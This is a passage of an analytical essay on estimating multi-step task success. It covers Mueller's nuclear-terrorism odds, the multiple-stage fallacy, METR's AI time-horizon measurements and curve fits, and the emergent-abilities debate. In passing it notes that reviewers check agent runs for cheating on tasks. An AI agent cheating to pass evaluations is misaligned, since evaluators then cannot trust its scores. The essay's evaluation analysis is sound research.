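All of these problems get worse when the odds of each step are guesses because nobody can run the task. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) lists 20 hurdles that a terrorist group would have to clear to build and set off a nuclear bomb. He gives the group a 50% chance at each, which he considers absurdly generous. The product is one in 1,048,576. With a one in three chance at each hurdle, it is about one in 3.5 billion.

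Mueller tried to choose hurdles that are effectively independent, but he concedes a few connections, such as that a group that recruits for loyalty rather than skill is less likely to be caught but also less likely to build a working bomb. Even if such connections made success a thousand times more likely, he argues, the odds would only rise from one in 3.5 billion to one in 3.5 million. He thinks other routes, such as stealing a finished weapon, are even less likely to succeed. A hundred attempts, each with a 50% chance of clearing each hurdle, would together have about a one in 10,000 chance of producing a success.

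A factor of a thousand is a small allowance when 20 guesses multiply together. If the group clears each hurdle 80% of the time instead of 50%, its chance is one in 87, about 12,000 times higher. At 90% it is one in eight. Mueller may be right that the real odds per hurdle are far below these, but his result depends almost entirely on that judgement, which the multiplication does little to support.

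In 2016 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this style of argument the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

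Yudkowsky's main objection is that people don't really condition on the earlier stages. They estimate the chance of passing stage five from their current beliefs, even though a candidate who reaches stage five has already shown those beliefs to be wrong. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities like 90% for fear of sounding overconfident. As a result, they can make anything look nearly impossible by dividing it into enough stages.

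Mueller's list illustrates the last point. He remarks that one of his hurdles could as easily have been three. If the terrorist group has a 50% chance of clearing that hurdle, it must have about a 79% chance of clearing each of the three parts. Giving each part 50% instead cuts the final estimate to a quarter of what it was, without any new evidence about the group.

The obvious reply is that conditional probabilities do multiply if they are judged properly. Jeff Kaufman used the method to estimate the odds that cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them) will work, and Yudkowsky called the result a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). In his reply, which now appears beneath Yudkowsky's post, he said that his estimates were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely.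 He also wanted to see how well the method had worked elsewhere before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used it all the time.

Kaufman is right about the mathematics, but it is hard to condition each step's probability properly on success at the earlier steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group is highly competent and clears each of 20 hurdles 90% of the time. Otherwise it clears each one 50% of the time. Its chance of clearing the first hurdle is 54%, and multiplying 54% by itself for all 20 hurdles gives about one in 225,000. But its true chance of clearing all 20 is one in 82, almost entirely because it might be highly competent. A group that has cleared ten hurdles is 98% likely to be highly competent, and its chance of clearing the eleventh is 89%. Using 54% for every hurdle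 therefore gives an estimate about 2,700 times too low.

Expert estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) contrast Mueller's estimate of one in three billion with the political scientist Graham Allison's estimate of more than one in two. They treat both as annual probabilities, but Mueller's figure is for a single attempt by a single group. Matthew Bunn's estimate is 29% over a decade.

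Downes and Hobbs object to the fixed chain of steps as well as to the guesses. Engineers developed the method for machines such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at fairly stable rates, but terrorists respond to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose. Downes and Hobbs conclude that there is too little evidence for any overall number, and that such models are more useful for finding where experts disagree.

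Evaluators of AI agents can measure conditional probabilities instead of guessing them, by running the agent hundreds of times and counting how many runs get past each milestone. The measurements include the agent's retries and detours, but they hold only for the defences in the test, and real defenders may respond differently.

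## How does success fall with task length in the time-horizon data?

If every step brings another chance of failure, agents should fail more often on longer tasks, and p^n predicts how much more often. METR's time-horizon data, the best-known test of this on realistic work, cover tasks that take a person from one second to about 30 hours. The data record only whether each run succeeded, not how many steps it took, so human working time has to stand in for n.

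### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite that METR (2026) adopted in January has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives some examples. The shortest include factual questions about a programming language. A longer one, which takes a programmer about eight hours, is to speed up a program that simulates trades by writing code for graphics chips.

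METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. They have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

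An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The agent's working time doesn't affect the score. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR fits this curve to each model's results:

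S = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and S is 50%. The formula is easier to read as odds, because it makes the odds of success equal to (h/t)^β. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has odds of four to one (80%) on a 15-minute task, even odds on a one-hour task, and odds of one to four (20%) on a four-hour task. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate s:

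t_s = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

The next table shows some of METR's January 2026 estimates. The last row is for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
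| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Only the last row includes the correction.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, METR puts the doubling time at 131 days on the new task suite and 165 days on the old one. Changing the suite had a larger effect on the estimates for some individual models, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering that of a later version of GPT-4 by 57%.

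As on τ-bench, success depends heavily on the task. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs per task would give mixed results on 97% of tasks.

### A constant chance of failing per minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained METR's first results with the multiplication rule. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by h:

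S = 2^(−t/h)

This formula is p^n with minutes in place of steps. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 2^(−1/60), or 98.85%, chance of getting through each minute, and multiplying that chance over 60 minutes gives 50%. The length of each step doesn't matter, because the formula uses only the total time.

The horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The formula has only one number to fit, while METR's has two. Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

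Horizons at other success rates follow from the formula for H. The 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the 131-day doubling time, the delay would be a little over two years.

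Ord plotted this curve against METR's data for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, well within the margin of error. The curve does much worse on Claude Opus 4.6, predicting an 80% horizon of almost four hours from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, while METR's March 2026 fit gives about 1 hour 10 minutes.

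People didn't fit the formula either. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.4%, and people succeeded more than 50 times as often as that. Ord gave the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The chart also combines people of different abilities, which would make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant for each person.

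### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton tested the constant hazard by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data. This adds the shape parameter κ:

S = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's formula when κ is 1, but when κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, in proportion to t^(κ−1). Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of the hazard after one hour, and at the human value it is 23%. At the human value, a person with a 50% chance of success on a task of an hour and a half would have a 22% chance on a 12-hour task, which also matches METR's chart.

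The following month, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. Ord also noticed that κ had hardly changed over the years. Newer models have a lower hazard at every point in a task, but their hazard doesn't fall any faster as the task goes on.

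A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same falling hazard even if agents don't get more reliable as they work through each task, and GPT-5's results show that METR's suite is such a mixture. Ord had raised this possibility in 2025. Hamilton's result rules out a single half-life for the whole suite, but each task could still have its own constant hazard.

METR's logistic curve also implies a falling hazard whenever β is 1 or less, so the two rival curves agree about the direction.

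### How the curves differ on very short and very long tasks

The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, though the logistic fits slightly better. They differ mainly at success rates far from 50%. The table compares them for a model with a one-hour horizon. Setting β to 0.73 makes the logistic curve agree with the Weibull curve at 80% as well as at 50%.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.73 |
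|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 7.4 hours | 20 hours |
| 1% | 6.6 hours | 23 hours | 524 hours |

Ord reports a larger gap between the fitted curves than the table shows, with the Weibull 99% horizon only a twentieth of the logistic one. The gap depends on where the curves agree. In the table they agree at 50% and 80%, and the 99% horizons differ about twofold. If they agreed at 50% and 20% instead, the 99% horizons would differ elevenfold. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as the more plausible before seeing the data, but mainly concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

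METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, explaining that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds under METR's fitted curve and about ten minutes under a constant hazard.

The bottom rows of the table matter more for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker who can try many times may need only a 10% or even 1% chance of success. At 1%, the task length ranges from less than a day's work to 13 working weeks, depending on the formula. For a project that would take a person 160 hours, about a month of work, a constant hazard gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 0.01% chance of success, while METR's fitted curve gives it about 18%. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so both figures are extrapolations. An evaluator who uses one of these curves to estimate a low chance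 of success is relying on the choice of formula.

### How uncertain is one model's horizon?

In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's results with eleven other methods, including the Weibull curve and several that assume no formula. Across reasonable methods, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, and many raised the 80% horizon.

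Part of the reason is that models sometimes fail very easy tasks. With a 12-hour horizon and β at 1, the logistic curve predicts one failure in about 700 runs of a one-minute task. If the model actually fails one in 50, the curve has to be flatter everywhere to fit, with β at about 0.6. A flatter curve has a shorter 80% horizon. It also tends to have a longer 50% horizon, because the suite has no very long tasks to constrain the fit at that end.

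METR demonstrated the effect by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results it had left out. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. The Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions were about equally accurate. With the common slope, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is a little over eight hours. If one slope suits every model, progress has moved the curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape, which agrees with Ord's observation that κ has stayed much the same.

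A few tasks can also change the estimated horizon a lot. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the machine-learning ones.

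The human times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, because the highest values in any noisy set of measurements tend to be overestimates. METR simulated adding more noise and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40% with the standard logistic curve, although METR warns that the method is very uncertain.

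Another correction lengthens the horizons instead, because METR ignores people's failed attempts, which makes tasks look quicker than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account and got horizons 28–47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

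The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If all the tasks really take twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. That would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and the growth rate would be wrong as well.

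### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

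Nguyen and Fithian conclude that lengthening a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth on METR's chart in the GPT-4 era was therefore easier to achieve than it looks.

A constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per minute of task length, can't produce this pattern. Under a constant hazard, an agent that solves 90% of two-minute tasks would solve 0.9^15, or 21%, of 30-minute tasks. If the two kinds of task are about equally difficult, the agent solves about the same share of both. So either the longer tasks don't have more points where the agent can fail, or the agent is less likely to fail at each one.

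On average, their curves predicted held-out tasks better than METR's common-slope curve on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from six older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their curves are almost identical to METR's, so they barely change the estimates for current systems.

It matters more for forecasts, because a similar flat or steep stretch could exist among longer tasks. If week-long tasks were barely harder for AI than two-day tasks, a horizon could jump from two days to a week with little real improvement. A curve that assumes a steady rise would not show this.

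Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of each model's ability, made without converting anything into minutes. The two matched almost exactly after rescaling. METR's horizons may therefore measure ability on this suite well, even where they are inaccurate as estimates of the length of task a model can do.

### Running out of long tasks

METR can only use its suite to measure a model that fails a fair number of the tasks, and by early 2026 the best models were failing too few. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. That is why the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to about eight or 20 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview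 to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

METR's updated assessment of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.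 It gives the doubling time of METR's earlier chart as four months, in line with the 131 days that METR had estimated for models since 2023.

Models did worse at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to show, as when a researcher chooses what to work on next.

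This limits what we can learn about an attack from a time horizon. If one step of a long project depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a plan is worth weeks of effort, it could be a bottleneck step even for a model that completes very long coding tasks. METR's older horizons would not show this, because they come from tasks that a program can score.

### Is human time a fair count of steps?

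Human time predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, which is the best evidence that human time measures something like the number of chances to fail. But Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of paid work, in which human time predicted AI success poorly. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and cyber tasks have their own horizons.

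METR observes that even on software tasks, agents take fewer actions than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. If a new model does the same work in half as many steps, its horizon doubles without any improvement in step reliability. Growth in h can therefore come from more reliable steps, fewer steps or better recovery from mistakes, and pass-or-fail results on whole tasks can't separate the three. Dividing an attack into steps and calculating p from a published horizon would give a number with little meaning.

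The human times also depend on who does the work. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the system would take less time, so an evaluator who compares an experienced specialist's time estimate for an attack with METR's horizons will underestimate how hard the attack is for AI.

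Real work also has less clear instructions than METR's tasks, and success is harder to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with METR-style horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Since METR didn't measure the longer figures directly, some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

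Finally, METR counts only work that people couldn't easily split up and do in parallel. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. That is reasonable for measuring how well an agent handles one long, connected piece of work. But even a long time horizon doesn't show how likely a model is to succeed at an operation that needs all 1,000 answers to be right. That chance is the product of 1,000 probabilities. A model that solves each problem 99% of the time, with one try at each, would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts.

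## Do steady gains per step produce sudden jumps in capability?

A model that solves each of 1,000 problems 99% of the time almost never gets them all right. At 99.9% per problem, it would get them all right 37% of the time. At 99.99%, which is less than one percentage point above where it started, it would do so 90% of the time.

A "sudden" jump in capability can mean that success rises steeply as step reliability improves, that it rises fast in calendar time, or that it is much higher in one model than in its predecessor. For large n, p^n makes success rise steeply with step reliability, but this doesn't make the rise fast in calendar time. The difference in success between two releases depends on what the developer changed and how long evaluators waited between tests.

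### How steep is the rise?

The table shows how much step reliability has to improve to take a task from a 10% to a 90% chance of success.

| Steps | p for 10% success | p for 90% success | Gain in percentage points | Factor by which errors must fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 80 | 9 |
| 10 | 79.4% | 99.0% | 19.5 | 20 |
| 32 | 93.1% | 99.67% | 6.6 | 21 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.89% | 2.2 | 22 |
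| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.989% | 0.22 | 22 |

The rise in task success per percentage point of step reliability gets steeper in proportion to the number of steps. But the proportional cut in the per-step error rate needed to produce the same rise hardly changes once a task has ten steps or more.

Whether long tasks go from failure to success faster than short ones depends on how p, the chance of success at each step, improves over time. If p rose by one percentage point a month, success on a ten-step task would take about 20 months to go from 10% to 90%, and success on a 100-step task would take about two. If the error rate per step instead halved at regular intervals, both tasks would take about the same time. The steady doubling of time horizons looks much more like regular halving of the error rate, although horizons can also grow because agents need fewer steps or recover better from mistakes.

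### How long does the rise take?

If the hazard of failure is constant throughout a task, a model's success rate is S = 2^(−t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the model's 50% time horizon. Success is 10% when t/h is 3.32 and 90% when t/h is 0.152, so h has to grow by a factor of 21.9 to raise success on the same task from 10% to 90%. That takes about 4.5 doublings, or about 18 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

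Longer tasks reach a given success rate later, but in this calculation their length does not affect how long success takes to rise from 10% to 90%. If today's best model has a ten-hour horizon, a 20-hour task will reach 50% success in four months and a 160-hour task in 16 months, but both will take 18 months to go from 10% to 90%.

If the hazard falls during the task, the rise is slower. It takes 4.45/κ doublings for a Weibull curve. For METR's logistic curve, it takes 6.3/β doublings, because the odds must increase by a factor of 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. The next table uses the same values of κ and β as the earlier comparison of the curves.

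| Curve | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Time at four months each | Doublings from 1% to 10% | Time at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.5 | 18 months | 1 | 4 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 7.4 | 30 months | 1.7 | 7 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.73 | 8.7 | 35 months | 4.7 | 19 months |

With a constant hazard, doubling the horizon doesn't produce a sudden jump in the success rate on a task. Each doubling turns the success rate into its square root, so a rate of 1% rises to 10%, then 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. A single doubling adds at most 25 percentage points, when it raises the rate from 25% to 50%.

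Sudden jumps are more concerning at very low success rates, which matter when an attacker can make many attempts. With a constant hazard, one doubling raises the success rate on a task from 0.01% to 1% in four months. With the logistic curve, the same hundredfold increase takes about nine doublings, or three years.

The speed of the rise also depends on the pace of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, which would stretch the 18 months to 29. More recent evidence suggests a faster rise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz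 (2026) adds that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

If horizons sped up by the same factor, the constant-hazard rise would take about nine months, with a range of six to 14. That assumption is very uncertain because the comparison is based on an index that combines many benchmarks, not on time horizons.

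Errors in measuring the horizons matter less here. A systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considered possible, would shift the date at which a task reaches 50% by about five months. If the error is the same for every model, it would not change the length of the rise.

### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden jumps for years before anyone measured time horizons, but they plotted success against model size rather than date. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise.

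"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of cases in which a capability appeared suddenly as models grew. GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers until it reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA did the same until it reached 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

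A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced many of these jumps. Their explanation is the product rule. If a model gets each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability roughly p^L. They assume that p rises smoothly with model size, as the model's general prediction error falls.

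For a five-digit answer, raising the per-digit accuracy p from 50% to 70% to 90% cuts the average number of wrong digits evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied sudden jumps in GPT-3 models' scores on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer, instead of marking it right or wrong, the scores improved steadily. With right-or-wrong marking but many more questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. A short test can hide this ability, because a model that is right one time in 1,000 has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

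They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed cases came. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million), so a few would look like jumps by chance. Finally, they deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in small image-recognition models by giving credit only if the model classified every image in a set correctly.

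Only exact-match scoring works like a chain of steps. A multiple-choice question has a single answer, and its score jumps for a different reason, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a threshold on a continuous score. In the paper's general form, the chance that the underlying score exceeds a fixed cut-off can rise sharply even if the score itself rises smoothly. On a question with two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% confidence in the right one goes from zero to full marks.

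Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make steady gains look like emergence. They called this an incomplete explanation, since abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where there are no per-step success rates to multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues answered part of that objection using the BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA seemed to jump under multiple-choice scoring. The jumps disappeared when they scored the probability that LaMDA gave to the right answer.

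### Does a smoother score make the danger smoother?

According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer thought the result might end the worry about unpredictable models. But the paper itself says only that some claimed jumps were mirages, and it doesn't rule out real jumps in language models.

Even where the explanation is right, I doubt it removes the reason to worry. Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people want the exact answer. If someone asks for 15 + 23, 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong. Likewise, an attacker who stops one step short of the data hasn't stolen any, so giving partial credit doesn't make the rise in completed attacks less steep.

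Wei's reply is stronger on whether smooth scores give warning. Wei knew of no substantial evidence that anyone could use them to predict when a model would start getting whole answers right. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss, its average error in predicting text, from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but other behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation. The scores that were supposed to be smooth were also not always so. For example, loss had a large kink on a test of converting phonetic spelling into ordinary text.

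In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University noted that the Stanford team hadn't explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when. In the same article, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even on one-step predictions and continuous scores.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post argues that the steep curve is the one that matters for reasoning tasks, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. It also points out that people often don't know how to divide a task into steps until someone has solved it, so before then they have no smooth measure of progress.

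### Skills that multiply

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how an ability that depends on the product of several skills emerges during training. They trained a small image generator on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images included large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue triangles. To draw a small blue triangle, the model had to combine three skills it could only have learned separately.

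The model learned shape and size by about the fourth pass through the data. Colour took until around the 40th pass, because most of the training images were red. The average of the three skills rose fairly smoothly, but their product stayed low until the model learned colour, then rose sharply. The team found a partly similar pattern in photographs of faces, though they warn against applying the results directly to large models.

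They also offer a simple model of the process. Suppose a task needs n skills, and the model picks up each missing skill with probability q in each period of training. The chance that it has all of them after t periods is

(1 − (1 − q)^t)^n

Here too, needing more skills delays the rise in the chance of success but doesn't make the rise itself faster. With q at 10%, the chance reaches 50% after 26 periods for ten skills, 48 for 100 and 70 for 1,000. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 28 periods for ten skills and about 29 for 100 or 1,000. Okawa and colleagues say that the rise gets much sharper as n grows, which is true only relative to the wait before it.

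### What the newer evidence adds

By 2026 few researchers argued that the choice of score explains all reported jumps in capability, or none of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that it explains some but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside the models.

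One of the best-studied cases involves induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier copy of the current text and predict that the same text will follow again. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the models they studied. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

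Even so, a model can change sharply without any single part of it changing sharply. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which many such heads developed gradually and together produced the sharp transition.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested causes directly by altering a handful of attention heads (the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it uses). These changes could bring out a capability before the model would have acquired it naturally. The paper argues that models learn many separate skills abruptly, and that bigger models learn them sooner on average. When many small jumps happen at different times, their total looks smooth.

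The 18-month figure calculated earlier describes average success over many tasks of the same length. If one attack depends on a few skills that models learn abruptly, its success rate could go from nearly zero to high within a single training run, while the average over similar tasks climbs steadily. METR found that GPT-5 either always or never solved most tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. One would expect this result if success on individual tasks often jumps suddenly, but it doesn't prove that it does.

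Average scores have become more predictable. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best scores that models reach with a given amount of training computation. They fitted their curves to earlier generations of models and tested them on later ones. The coverage error was below 2% on four of six benchmarks. But in mathematical reasoning, which involves long chains of steps, newer models kept exceeding the limits estimated from older ones.

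Other methods extrapolate from small models to large ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work that predicts a larger model's loss from models trained with about a twentieth of the computation. Barez and colleagues present a method for predicting emergence. Training a small model further on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and the size of that shift predicts whether a model with up to four times the computation will have the ability. The two largest versions of PaLM differed by more than that, with roughly a tenfold gap in computation.

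The evidence for early warnings from inside a model is weaker. Nearly all of it is retrospective, according to Barez and colleagues, because researchers find the finished mechanism and then search earlier saved versions of the model for its beginnings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) compares warning signs whose accuracy has not been scored to weather lore, and sets out a stricter test. Its researchers published their methods before collecting the data and forecast when each training run would acquire an ability. They also included runs they had deliberately prevented from acquiring it, so that they could count false alarms. This is the right kind of test, but even a good forecast of when an ability will appear in training would not be enough to predict when a model will complete an attack.

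### What can cause a real jump?

Removing a bottleneck is the clearest case of a sudden jump. Suppose a task has nine steps that each succeed 99% of the time and one that succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.9%. Making the nine good steps perfect would raise it only to 1%, so even years of progress on them would be hard to notice. Raising the weak step to 90% instead would increase the chance of finishing to 82%.

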